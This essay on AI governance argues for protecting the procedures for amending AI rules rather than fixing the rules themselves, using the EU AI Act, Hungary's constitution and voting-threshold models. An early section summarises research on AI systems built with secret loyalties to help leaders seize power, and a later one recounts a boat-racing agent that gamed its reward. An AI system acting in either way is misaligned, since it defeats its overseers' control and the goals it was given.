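# Entrenching revisable procedures instead of fixed rules for AI governance

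## The case against fixed AI rules, and the procedural reply

Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than an ordinary rule, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote. Most people who want to entrench something about AI have in mind a substantive rule, which sets out what people may or may not do, such as a ban on companies training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power without a licence. Procedural entrenchment instead protects the procedures for writing, reviewing and changing rules, and leaves the rules' content open to revision. The computing threshold would remain open to revision, but it would be hard to change who may move it, whose consent they need and how often they must review it.

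Interest in entrenching revisable procedures comes from two conflicting worries about advanced AI. One is that the people who control it may become too powerful to restrain unless limits are set now. The other is that nobody yet understands the technology well enough to write good rules, which makes this a bad time to write lasting ones.

### Obedient AI and the case for early checks

Much AI safety research aims to build systems that reliably do what their principal (the person or group whose instructions they follow) wants. Success would prevent misalignment but leave the danger of misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes this point about artificial general intelligence that it assumes could dominate all of humanity. The people whose goals such a system faithfully pursued would hold more power than anyone has held before, and plausibly no human deserves that much trust.

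Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe how this could end in a seizure of power, even in an established democracy. Anyone planning a coup today needs human supporters, and some of the people they ask will refuse. Military and political leaders who could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them would not need those supporters. Davidson et al. add that leaders of AI projects could build secret loyalties into systems that others then rely on, and that a few senior people could keep superhuman abilities in weapons development, persuasion or hacking to themselves. Their remedies are mostly rules and audits, plus wider access to the strongest systems and several independent suppliers for critical government AI.

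A principal who is already strong enough can ignore all of these remedies, so timing matters a great deal to the people who want them. The capability gap is the lead in power that control of advanced AI gives some actors over those meant to oversee them. While the gap is small, the eventual winners still need other people's cooperation and may not know that they will win, so they have some reason to accept limits. Once it is large, they have much less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) fairly cautions that concentrated power does not prove that catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one must explain why the available means of correction would fail. Advocates of early checks answer that the powerful would dismantle those means first, so their case depends heavily on how easily safeguards can be removed.

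### The frozen-rules objection

Critics answer that whoever locks in rules early also locks in the ignorance of the people who wrote them. As an argument with its premises laid out, the objection runs:

1. People who write rules for AI now know little about what the technology will become or which of its harms will turn out to matter.
2. So some of the rules they write will be mistaken.
3. Entrenchment makes a rule hard to change whether or not the rule is mistaken.
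4. A mistaken rule that stays in force does damage, and usually more damage as the technology moves away from what its authors had in mind.
5. Waiting would bring better knowledge at a tolerable cost.
6. Therefore lawmakers should not entrench rules for AI now.

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, the American legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) make a similar argument about ordinary statutes. They call these statutes sticky because businesses reorganise around a new law, the people who do the compliance work it creates gain an interest in keeping it, and inertia keeps even a badly designed law in place. They compare passing detailed AI statutes now to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". They point to bills in California and New York that used a threshold of training compute to single out the very largest models. Many more models than the drafters intended have crossed that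 threshold or soon will. If a statute that a bare majority can repeal is this hard to shift, one that needs two thirds will be harder, so their evidence strengthens premise 3. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that lawmakers should protect the future from the law instead of trying to make the law "future-proof".

Premises 1 to 4 are hard to deny. Most of the disagreement is about premise 5, the claim that waiting does little harm. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) accept nearly everything that comes before it. They write that governments have been terrible at predicting technology and that regulatory regimes are stickier than one would expect. But they argue that it takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers, so a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably have missed its chance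 to respond in proportion. This is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, described in Futures Garden's short primer *Collingridge Dilemma*. While a technology is young, people could easily change its course but cannot see why they should, and by the time they can, change has become slow and expensive. A prospective capability gap makes the dilemma worse, because delay also gives bargaining power to the people the rules are supposed to restrain.

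Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely mostly on the common law, in which judges apply old standards such as reasonable care to new facts, one case at a time. That seems workable for their own examples, defamation by a chatbot and accidents with autonomous machines. It is poorly suited to a seizure of power, where part of the damage is that courts lose the ability to hold the defendant accountable.

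### A near miss: the EU AI Act

The European Union's original proposal for its AI Act is a good example of the problem critics see in fixed rules. The proposal, published by the European Commission, the EU's executive, in April 2021, sorted AI by use. It set strict duties for software that screens job applicants, for example, but not for spam filters. This assumed that every system has an intended purpose. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, has no particular purpose, and the same model can help with a medical diagnosis and write a birthday poem. Boine and Rolnick (2023) subtitled their paper on the problem, *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, "trying to fit a square peg into ...".

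Lawmakers added a separate regime for general-purpose models before they adopted the Act in June 2024. What this shows is disputed, but on a bleak reading they were mostly lucky. The Commission had avoided narrow technical terms so that the law would last, but the draft classified AI by purpose, and no flexible interpretation could make that work for models without a specific purpose. Lawmakers could replace this structure only because the Act was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If they had adopted it sooner, they would have written the wrong structure into law.

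Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, disputes that ChatGPT took the negotiators by surprise. Uuk heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and helped shape the provisions in question. He is therefore not neutral, but the dates support his account. The institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August, and Uuk recalls that it and other groups warned in that month's consultation that the proposal did not deal with general-purpose AI. The Council, where member state governments negotiate EU law, took up the question in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release.

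Its first answer, however, was an exemption, which Uuk's account omits. The Slovenian presidency's text, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), provided that releasing a general-purpose system should not "as such" trigger any of the law's obligations. The duties would fall on whoever later gave the system a specific purpose, according to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021). Six months later the French presidency deleted the exemption and brought general-purpose systems back within the law's scope if they might be used for high-risk purposes, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). By 6 December 2022 the governments had agreed that some of the high-risk requirements should apply to these systems and had left the details to a later implementing act, a form of secondary legislation,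 according to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). The European Parliament proposed its own tiers of duties for foundation models in June 2023. The compromise of December 2023 gave every provider of a general-purpose model some baseline duties, with lighter ones for open-source models and stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk.

Uuk is right that people saw the gap early and that the process adapted. He also concedes that ChatGPT made the gap politically impossible to ignore, which suggests that a warning alone might not have been enough. The process he describes also took place while the law was still a draft. To make the same repair after adoption, the EU would have needed a new proposal from the Commission and a new agreement between Parliament and Council, which took more than three years the first time. The structure would not have been permanently frozen,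 but it seems reasonable to guess that it would have stayed wrong for several years. Even the timely repair was incomplete. Providers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that lawmakers wrote the definition of "serious incident" for AI systems and never adapted it when they added the rules on models.

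The Slovenian episode complicates both sides' arguments. Because the draft was easy to change, governments could exempt the model makers, but they could also reverse the exemption within half a year. Entrenching the draft in December 2021 to prevent meddling would have protected the exemption too.

### When a rule comes apart from its purpose

The AI Act's trouble is an example of what *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls governance misspecification. Lawmakers usually cannot write their purpose directly into a rule, so they use a proxy, a term or number that is easier to apply. The rule is misspecified when the proxy stops tracking the purpose and the rule no longer serves it. The term comes from AI research, where the objectives given to AI systems can fail in the same way. In 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI agent for points in a boat-racing game, assuming that a boat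 that raced well would score well. The agent drove in tight circles collecting points, crashed repeatedly, sometimes caught fire and never finished the course.

A standard example in law is the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's imaginary rule against vehicles in a park. If its purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes, it is overinclusive, since it bans vehicles that emit none. If its purpose is to keep out loud music, it is underinclusive, since it allows loudspeakers. Drones, which nobody had in mind when the rule was new, make it even harder to apply. A rule can be an imperfect proxy for its purpose and still be worth having. A 55-mile-an-hour speed limit is easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60.

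Two cases show how much depends on what happens after the proxy fails. In 1992 the US Congress, convinced that digital audio tape recorders would soon be in every home, attached royalties to digital recording equipment and wrote a definition that left out music stored on a computer's hard drive. A federal appeals court held that the law did not cover an early MP3 player, which copied its music from hard drives, and the statute was obsolete less than six years after enactment. Nevada did better with its 2011 law on driverless cars, which accidentally covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature repealed the law and passed a more careful one.

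The US controls on supercomputer exports are the most instructive case because officials kept revising them. In 1991 the threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second. The Clinton administration raised it six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85,000 million. But in the late 1990s people learned to link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, and after that no threshold would have worked. Officials could easily change the number, and they kept doing so after it had stopped meaning much. The government didn't abandon the measure until 2006. Limits on the computing power used to train AI models could become outdated in the same way. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5.

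Fixed rules can also be evaded. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the superpowers promised not to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then built a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, which the treaty did not forbid. The Soviets did not agree to a ban covering such missiles until twelve years after the treaty. Entrenching a substantive rule therefore does not guarantee a strong safeguard, because a capable opponent can find a way around the wording, and entrenchment then makes the wording harder to fix.

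### The procedural reply

Defenders of early checks can grant the critics premises 1, 2 and 4 and still reject the conclusion by changing what they entrench. Under premise 3, entrenchment preserves mistakes in whatever it covers. If it covers only the way rules change, lawmakers can still correct a mistaken limit on computing power or a mistaken classification of AI systems. Defenders don't have to reject premise 5 in general either, because lawmakers can wait for better knowledge about the content of the rules while settling early who will decide and under what constraints. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar point about the tests that regulators rely on. It argues that replacing each worn-out test with a better one treats every failure as a local fault, and that the harder task is to design oversight that detects when its own instruments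 are failing and reforms itself.

The procedural reply succeeds only if the procedure meets two conditions. First, people must be able to use it to correct a mistaken rule in time, including when the mistake is in the rule's basic concepts and not just its numbers. Otherwise nobody can undo the mistake, which is the critics' original complaint. Second, the procedure must stop powerful actors from removing safeguards that restrain them. If they can remove one too easily, the early effort was wasted.

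An unamendable rule resists removal, and a rule that an official can rewrite at will is open to correction. Passing both tests is harder, because correcting a mistake and removing a safeguard are often the same legal act. When officials raised the threshold for supercomputers, they were responding to a real change in the world market, but an exporter who cared nothing for national security would have asked for the same amendment. Anyone who wants to remove a safeguard will describe it as a mistake. A procedure therefore has to separate good changes from bad ones indirectly, by setting who must agree, how long they must wait and what evidence they must produce.

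Proposals that look procedural can neglect one of the tests. Winter and Bullock want governments to build expertise and flexible legal authority now, and to hold back on substantive rules until the need is clear. Their proposal does well on correction. But the four assumptions behind it concern uncertainty, the need for oversight and long lead times, not the risk that a government would use its new options to entrench itself. Davidson and colleagues worry about a scenario in which the head of state may be the principal.

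Revisable procedures also face a practical objection. Dickinson and Frazier recommend self-correcting statutes if legislators insist on legislating, but predict that the United States probably won't enact them, because voters reward visible action and punish anything that looks like backtracking. A defender might answer that this is a reason to make revision compulsory in advance, so that no politician has to volunteer for it. Another puzzle is that a procedure that keeps everything else open to revision must itself be protected from some changes.

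The main devices are these:

- An amendment rule fixes who must agree before anyone can change another rule, and through self-entrenchment it can protect itself against change by an easier route.
- Voting thresholds and waiting periods set how hard a change is.
- A veto point is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a change.
- Under a sunset clause, a rule or power expires on a set date unless someone renews it.
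- A review clause obliges an authority to re-examine a rule at a set time or event, without making the rule expire.
- Delegated updating lets a regulator change specified details of a law without a new law, as the Commission can with some annexes of the AI Act.
- Some laws fix only a duty and leave each company to write the content, for instance its own safety plan.

Amendment rules, thresholds and vetoes mostly help meet the binding test. Sunset clauses, reviews and delegated updating mostly help with correction, but they also help patient opponents, because a safeguard can lapse or be weakened by a friendly regulator without anyone voting against it.

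## The rule for changing the rules

A procedure that leaves everything else open to revision must itself be protected from easy change. Suppose an AI statute sets a computing threshold for licences and requires a two-thirds vote to change it. If a simple majority can change the two-thirds clause, a majority that dislikes the threshold can delete the clause in one vote and change the threshold in a second vote the same day. An amendment rule therefore needs self-entrenchment, which means that changing the rule takes at least as much agreement as the rule itself requires.

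Even careful drafters can protect a rule without protecting the clause that entrenches it. Article V of the US Constitution provides that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but it does not protect that provision from amendment. Lawyers have long argued over whether the usual three quarters of the states could first repeal the provision and then take a senator away from an unwilling state, though nobody has tried.

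### Which voting rules would survive a vote

The economists Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, asked which voting rules would last in a group that can vote to replace them. In their model, a constitution is a pair of numbers, (s, S). A proposed change on ordinary business passes if at least s of the n voters support it. Changing s takes S votes. The constitution is self-stable if, for every alternative threshold, fewer than S voters prefer that alternative to s. In that case, no proposal to change s would pass.

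The model assumes self-entrenchment. Barberà and Jackson mention in a footnote that one could add a rule for changing S, and another for changing that rule. Stopping at a pair of rules amounts to using S at every higher level.

Voters in the model don't value thresholds for their own sake. They choose a threshold before they know which side they will be on. Voter i knows only the probability, pᵢ, that she will want the change when it comes up, and she gets 1 if the group's decision matches her wish and 0 if it doesn't. Her expected payoff from a threshold s is therefore:

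Uᵢ(s) = pᵢ × (chance that at least s − 1 others want change) + (1 − pᵢ) × (chance that at most s − 1 others want change)

Lowering the threshold from three votes to two changes the result only when exactly two people want change. She therefore wants two votes to be enough if, in that situation, she would probably be one of the two. Her favourite threshold is the smallest number of supporters that would probably include her, and she likes other thresholds less the further they are from it in either direction.

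A voter's preferred threshold for change depends on how likely she is to want change compared with everyone else. Even if every member of a group has the same 1% chance of wanting change, they all prefer simple majority, because in any split each of them is more likely to be on the larger side. Disagreement about the threshold comes from differences between voters. In a group of ten where four members almost never want change and six almost always do, the four want a threshold of eight and the six want a threshold of four. If the group decides everything by majority, including the threshold, the six have exactly the votes they need to lower it to four.

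This is the danger in using one number for both purposes, and it can get worse. In another of the paper's examples, no threshold at all is stable. There are five voters. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each have a one-half chance of wanting change, voter 4 has a chance of 3/8 and voter 5 a chance of 3/16. Their favourite thresholds come out as 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. For the first three it is a very close call. The chance that exactly two people want change and voter 1 is one of them is about 18.0%, and the chance that exactly two do and she isn't one of them is about 17.8%. If the threshold for ordinary business is also the number of votes needed to change it, this happens:

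| Current threshold | Votes needed to change it | Who wants something else | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | All five prefer 2 | Rises to 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Voters 4 and 5 prefer 3 | Rises to 3 |
| 3 | 3 | Voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer 2 | Falls to 2 |
| 4 | 4 | Voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 prefer 3 | Falls to 3 |
| 5 | 5 | All five prefer 4 | Falls to 4 |

The group ends up alternating between thresholds of two and three. If three votes decide ordinary business but changing that threshold takes four, voters 1, 2 and 3 would still prefer a threshold of two, but they are one vote short, so majority rule stays.

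Barberà and Jackson prove that a similar arrangement, with majority rule for ordinary business and unanimity for changing that rule, is self-stable in every society. At least one voter always doesn't want the threshold raised above a majority, and at least one doesn't want it lowered, so neither change can be unanimous. With an odd number of voters, requiring all but one to agree to a change is enough to keep majority rule stable. Majority rule is also an attractive rule to stabilize because it gives the voters the highest total expected payoff.

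Unanimity is hard to reach, though, and most real constitutions require less. The common combination of majority rule with a two-thirds amendment rule is not always self-stable. Consider a group of sixteen voters, of whom eleven almost always want change and five almost never do. A majority is nine votes, but the eleven would rather have a threshold of six, and they have the two-thirds vote needed to adopt it. The paper shows that the combination is self-stable if, roughly, the group is not too lopsided. More precisely, each voter's odds of wanting change are compared with a weighted average of everyone else's odds, and at least a third of the voters, but no more than two thirds, must be above that average.

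The model is stylised. It has a fixed set of voters with equal votes who decide independently, and political parties do not work like that. Barberà and Jackson also do not claim to show which constitutions are better, only which would last. A self-stable constitution can keep a mistake in place for a century. Still, the model shows that the strain on an amendment rule comes from a large bloc that expects to be on the same side of every future vote. A sudden shift of power could create such a bloc.

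### A strong rule behind a weak one

Until 2000, a school bond or school tax measure in California needed two thirds of the votes cast. But Californians can also put propositions on the ballot, and a proposition needs only half, even when it changes the threshold for other votes. In 2000, Proposition 39 proposed cutting the threshold for school measures to 55%. Barberà and Jackson report that it passed with 53.4%, too little to approve a school bond under either the old rule or the new one. Barberà and Jackson call a two-thirds rule that half the voters can amend "inherently unstable".

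Whether the result was good depends on one's view of school bonds. People who believed that a stubborn third of voters was depriving the schools of money saw a mistake corrected, while those who relied on the two-thirds rule to keep their taxes down lost a safeguard and learned that a simple majority could always have removed it.

The draft EU constitution of 2003 handled the same problem properly. In areas where national ministers had to decide unanimously, the heads of government could switch the ministers to qualified majority voting, but only if the heads of government all agreed. Any government could therefore keep its veto.

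A supermajority requirement for changing rules can be bypassed if a simple majority can reinterpret them, as happened in the US Senate. Barberà and Jackson treat the Senate as roughly a (60%, 67%) body, since it takes 60 of 100 senators to end debate on a bill and 67 to change the Senate's rules. But in 2013, and again in 2017, a simple majority voted to overturn the presiding officer's reading of the rule on ending debate, without changing its text. The 2013 vote let a simple majority end debate on nominations for most posts, and the 2017 vote extended this to the Supreme Court.

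### Hungary, where one party can reach the threshold

In 2010 Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. The constitution required only a two-thirds vote for amendments, so Fidesz could change it alone. Hungarians had talked for years about writing a new constitution but had not expected that one government could do it alone, as Diritti Comparati's *A Flexible Constitution* recalls. According to *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation*, the constitution changed ten times within half a year. In April 2011 parliament adopted a new one, the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44, while two opposition parties boycotted the vote, as D&T's *New constitution passed* (2011) reported.

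The new text kept the old threshold. Amending it takes two thirds of all members, while "cardinal" laws need two thirds of the members present, according to the Library of the Hungarian Parliament's *Decisions requiring a qualified majority*. Such laws date from the transition from communism, when they were meant to force parties to compromise on subjects like elections and the courts. According to Beáta Bakó's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Fidesz added pensions, migration and some taxes to the list, bringing the number of cardinal laws above thirty, in the expectation that a later government with an ordinary majority would be stuck with its policies. This was crude substantive entrenchment, and the frozen-rules objection applies to it in full.

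Fidesz also made the electoral system more favourable to the strongest party by abolishing the second round in single-member districts and giving the winners there extra votes for their party lists. This helped it turn ordinary majorities into two-thirds majorities in later elections. A two-thirds rule applies to seats, and electoral law determines how votes become seats, so a party that controls the electoral law can reduce the share of votes it needs to meet the threshold without amending the rule itself.

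In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won its own two-thirds majority under the same system. On 13 July parliament passed the seventeenth amendment to the Fundamental Law by 139 votes to 6, with 133 of its 199 members needed to pass it. Spike's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reports that Fidesz boycotted the session and called the amendment an "unprecedented" assault on the democratic order. Euronews' *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) reports that President Tamás Sulyok, whom parliament had elected under Orbán, signed it on 18 July even though it ended his own term.

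Besides removing the president, the amendment narrows the range of laws that need a two-thirds majority, according to New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026). The drafters argued that the two-thirds laws needlessly restricted any government with a democratic majority too small to change the constitution, as Molnár (2026) reports in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* ("Orbán wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments"). As submitted in June, the bill kept the requirement for matters it treated as essential to a stable constitutional democracy, such as voting rights, the president's position and the Constitutional Court, but removed it from the laws on the national flag and coat of arms, trade in farmland, the central bank and the State Audit Office.

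That is close to what the procedural reply recommends, which is to keep protecting the rules on who votes and who judges but remove the protection from policies. However, Tisza could change Fidesz's policies only because it happened to win a landslide. With an ordinary majority, the two-thirds rule would have forced it to keep them all. The rule also failed to limit large winners, since one party has reached the threshold by itself in each of Hungary's last five elections.

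None of the changes New Vision lists would make the constitution harder to amend. Bakó thinks the present threshold is too easy to reach, and suggests adding a referendum or a constitutional assembly. For the rules on the Constitutional Court, she suggests a threshold of perhaps four fifths if the electoral system stays as it is. But if parliament wrote a four-fifths rule into a constitution that two thirds can amend, the next party with two thirds could remove it. California made the same mistake with lower thresholds. The four-fifths threshold would therefore also have to apply to repealing the rule.

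Tisza says it will deal with the problem through the electoral law. Its legal chief, Márton Melléthei-Barna, expects a more proportional system within two years, designed to make two-thirds majorities unlikely (Mészáros, *Melléthei-Barna Márton szerint másfél-két éven belül elfogadnak egy új választási törvényt*, 2026). The government has also begun work on a new constitution, which Magyar promised in June to put to a referendum (РИА Новости, *Мадьяр рассказал о разработке новой конституции в Венгрии*, 2026). In December it invited comments until 15 January on a bill setting the rules for drafting the constitution (Хартия'97, *В Венгрии начали работу над проектом новой конституции*, 2026). It is right to settle the procedure before the content, but the party that will write the procedure has enough votes to change it later.

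### How leaders get past a limit

According to Bayer's *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* (2026), Hungary's new majority has also limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted Orbán's past years toward the limit. Term limits are a good test of whether rules bind, because they restrain the most powerful person in the country, who often badly wants to escape them.

In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) looked for every president since 2000 who had reached the end of a constitutionally limited term, and found 234 in 106 countries. About a third tried to stay in office, or about half if the strongest democracies are excluded. All of those who tried used some legal procedure rather than ignoring the constitution outright, and 66% of the attempts included amending it.

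About 40% of these amendment efforts failed, mostly because of popular resistance. In Burkina Faso, protesters burned down the parliament building. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that an amendment gives opponents a visible event to organise around.

The routes that avoided a formal amendment are more worrying. Some presidents had a new constitution written and argued that it reset their term count, which worked every time. Others persuaded friendly courts to rule that the limit didn't apply, which failed only once. Handing the office to a controllable successor, as Vladimir Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev, failed two times in three. Some presidents also delayed elections. These four routes made up 44% of attempts. That and the 66% add up to more than 100%, presumably because some presidents tried more than one route.

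Courts did little to stop any of this. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court halted an attempt, when it blocked Álvaro Uribe's bid for a third term. Niger's court tried and failed. Courts helped in 30% of the cases where the president stayed on.

The figures show fairly clearly that a leader who faces a hard amendment rule looks for an easier legal act with the same effect. They are weaker evidence that the rules themselves restrain leaders. Two thirds of presidents left on time, but some may have felt bound while others were unpopular, tired or sure of losing, and the count doesn't separate them. The failure rate for amendments doesn't show that the thresholds caused the failures either, given how much the protests mattered.

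The clarity of the rule seems to matter too. China's government routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech and has never amended it. But when Xi Jinping wanted more than ten years as president, the party had the limit formally removed first. Breaking a vague promise is much easier to deny than exceeding a numerical limit.

### Can a rule authorise its own replacement?

Philosophers of law have found something odd in amendment rules that apply to themselves. The Danish jurist Alf Ross set out the puzzle in a 1969 article in the journal *Mind*, *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law*. Suppose Hungary's parliament used its two-thirds amendment rule to replace that rule with a four-fifths one. The legal reasoning would go like this:

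1. A change to the constitution is valid if and only if two thirds approve it.
2. Two thirds have approved a provision that a change is valid if and only if four fifths approve it.
3. Therefore a change is valid if and only if four fifths approve it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, which is the only reason to believe the conclusion. Ross held that the conclusion of a valid inference cannot contradict one of its premises. He also doubted that a rule can meaningfully refer to itself. Yet countries do amend their amendment rules, and people generally accept the results as valid.

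Ross's own solution was to suppose a more basic norm behind the constitution. This norm requires people to obey the authority that the amendment rule sets up until that authority names a successor, and then to obey the successor. On this view, parliament has transferred its power to a new holder rather than amended the rule. The drawback is that every legal system then contains one norm that no legal act can change.

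H.L.A. Hart, and later Joseph Raz, thought the contradiction disappears once the rules have dates. The two-thirds rule governs changes until the day the four-fifths rule takes effect, and the four-fifths rule governs them afterwards. The two rules conflict no more than last year's tax rate conflicts with this year's. This seems right to most people on first hearing, and it is probably enough for practical purposes. But it requires reading "until someone validly changes this" into every amendment rule, and a drafter who wrote "for ever" would object to that.

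The American philosopher Peter Suber, in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), accepted that the contradiction is real but argued that it does not matter. In his view, law gets its authority from acceptance rather than deduction, so a changed amendment rule is valid if officials and citizens accept it as valid, and they regularly do. Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which each move is a proposal to change the rules. Some rules start out immutable, and players can make one of these changeable only by a unanimous vote. The rule that requires unanimity is itself immutable at the start, but players can still remove it if they all agree.

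Nomic illustrates fairly well how self-entrenchment can block the easy way to change a rule without making the rule permanent. But if a rule's authority ultimately depends on acceptance, as Suber's theory holds, a leader whom officials will follow can get a new rule accepted without using the procedure in the old one. This fits the term-limit cases, in which crowds stopped more presidents than courts did.

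### Drafting for an AI statute or treaty

The first decision is where to put the amendment rule. In the United States and Britain, a legislature generally can't bind its successors by ordinary statute. If Congress passed an AI act with a clause requiring a two-thirds vote to amend it, a later Congress could repeal the act, clause included, by a simple majority. Hungary's cardinal laws are protected from ordinary majorities only because the constitution gives them that status. An AI statute can therefore get real protection from a constitutional provision, which is hard to obtain, or from a treaty.

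A treaty amendment normally binds only the states that consent to it, which is strong protection, but many treaties also let states leave. Any party can withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice, for example. The state that leads in AI may find it much easier to leave than to win an amendment, so the withdrawal clause deserves as much attention as the amendment clause. Drafters could lengthen the notice period, keep inspections running until it ends, or tie membership to a benefit the leading state would miss, such as access to other members' chips.

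A clause that protects only against "amendment" leaves opponents free to repeal the text, suspend it, or adopt a new agreement that supersedes it, much as presidents have used new constitutions to reset their term limits. Something like this would be better: "No one may amend, repeal, suspend or replace this article, or change who votes under it or how they are chosen, except by the procedure in this article." The wording covers voters because of what happened in Hungary. The treaty or statute should also specify who interprets the article, and the most powerful party should not appoint that interpreter.

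It is harder to decide whether to entrench definitions. A government that can redefine "advanced AI system" can make the law ineffective without changing any protected clause. But definitions are also what early drafters are most likely to get wrong, as the EU found with general-purpose models, and entrenching them would raise the objection to fixed rules again. A partial solution is to let the ordinary procedure widen a definition but require the amendment rule for any change that would release an existing developer from its duties. This favours caution, and a definition that turned out far too broad would be slow to fix.

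Everything else, including the computing thresholds and the lists of dangerous capabilities, should stay out of the protected article. Each substantive rule in it gives future majorities a legitimate reason to attack the whole article, and Tisza's drafters made good use of that reason in Hungary.

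## How hard should change be?

Drafters who know what belongs in a protected article still have to decide how many votes should be required to change it. Any threshold high enough to stop harmful changes will also stop some sound corrections.

### Two cost curves

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic account of this choice in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a person choosing a voting rule for her group before she knows what the group will vote on. She expects two kinds of cost.

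External costs are what a member loses when the group acts against her interests. They are highest when any single member can act in the group's name, fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, because she would then veto anything that hurt her. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number of people who must agree. She chooses the rule that makes the sum of the two costs lowest.

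Decision-making costs rise very steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs six votes out of nine and one member demands too much for hers, the others can turn to someone else. If it needs all nine, nobody can be replaced, so every member can hold out for the whole benefit of the deal. Buchanan and Tullock include deals that never happen in these costs, and think that in a large group the total might approach infinity.

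The best rule therefore depends on the subject. Where the group could badly harm a member, for instance by changing her property rights, she will want something close to unanimity. Their example is a zoning board that needs near-consensus among the neighbours before it changes the permitted use of a plot. For most ordinary government business she will accept a much lower threshold, because losing a vote harms her less and persuading everyone is not worth the effort.

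Buchanan and Tullock's model can mislead people who apply it to AI. External costs fall to zero at unanimity only because the model counts the harm from failing to act as a bargaining cost instead. The harm from an outdated AI rule comes from failing to act, so the external-cost curve leaves it out.

### Nine voters

In a small example of the trade-off, nine people vote independently on proposals to change a rule. Each backs a sound correction with probability 0.8 and a harmful change with probability 0.3. If a change needs k votes and each voter backs it with probability p, its chance of passing is the sum of C(9, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ʲ over every j from k to 9, where C(9, j) is the number of ways to pick j voters out of nine.

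| Votes needed | Sound corrections that pass | Harmful changes that pass | How much worse a harmful change must be to justify the last vote added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 9.9% | – |
| 6 | 91% | 2.5% | 0.9 times |
| 7 | 74% | 0.4% | 8.4 times |
| 8 | 44% | 0.04% | 78 times |
| 9 | 13% | 0.002% | 730 times |

The last column shows how many times more damaging it must be to pass a harmful change than to block a sound correction for each extra vote to be justified, assuming that the two kinds of proposal are equally common. Going from six votes to seven, for example, blocks another 17.6% of sound corrections and another 2.1% of harmful changes, so it is justified only if a harmful change does at least 17.6 ÷ 2.1, or about 8.4, times as much damage. Each further vote multiplies the required ratio by 9.3. If sound proposals are ten times as common as harmful ones, every figure in the column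 is ten times as large.

Requiring a sixth vote therefore blocks few useful corrections for each harmful change it stops, while requiring a ninth blocks a great many. Unanimity makes sense here only if a harmful change is more than 700 times as bad as a missed correction. People who worry about an AI-enabled coup may well accept that ratio for some changes, such as abolishing the court that hears complaints against the government, but it is hard to believe for a routine change to a computing threshold.

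Rejected proposals can also be reintroduced. If the group gives every proposal two chances to pass, a threshold of seven votes passes 93% of sound corrections and 0.9% of harmful changes, which is better on both counts than a single vote with a threshold of six. But these figures assume that the two votes are independent, when in reality most people who voted no will do so again. Repeated votes also help a patient opponent. Over ten attempts, a harmful change passes at least once 65% of the time if the threshold is five votes, and 4% of the time if it is seven.

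The assumption that matters most is that the voters are independent. With ninety independent voters and a two-thirds rule, nearly every sound correction would pass and practically no harmful change would, so the trade-off would almost disappear. Now suppose instead that there are nine voters and one powerful actor controls three of them. It always votes for harmful changes that benefit it and against corrections that restrain it, and the other six vote as before:

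| Votes needed | Corrections that pass | Harmful changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 58% |
| 6 | 26% | 26% |
| 7 | 0% | 7% |

With a threshold of six, the vote no longer separates good changes from bad ones. Raising the threshold still protects against the actor's own proposals, but at seven the actor alone can block every correction that others propose. No threshold fixes this, which is a reason to care about who holds the votes and to require agreement from several bodies that the same actor is unlikely to control.

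### Do easily amended constitutions last longer?

The best data on amendment rules come from national constitutions. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) lists the 792 constitutions that independent states adopted between 1789 and 2006 and records when each one ended. It counts a change as an amendment if it followed the existing procedure, and as a replacement if it did not. On average a constitution lasted 17 years, and only 19% reached fifty. The same scholars' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half last more than nineteen years.

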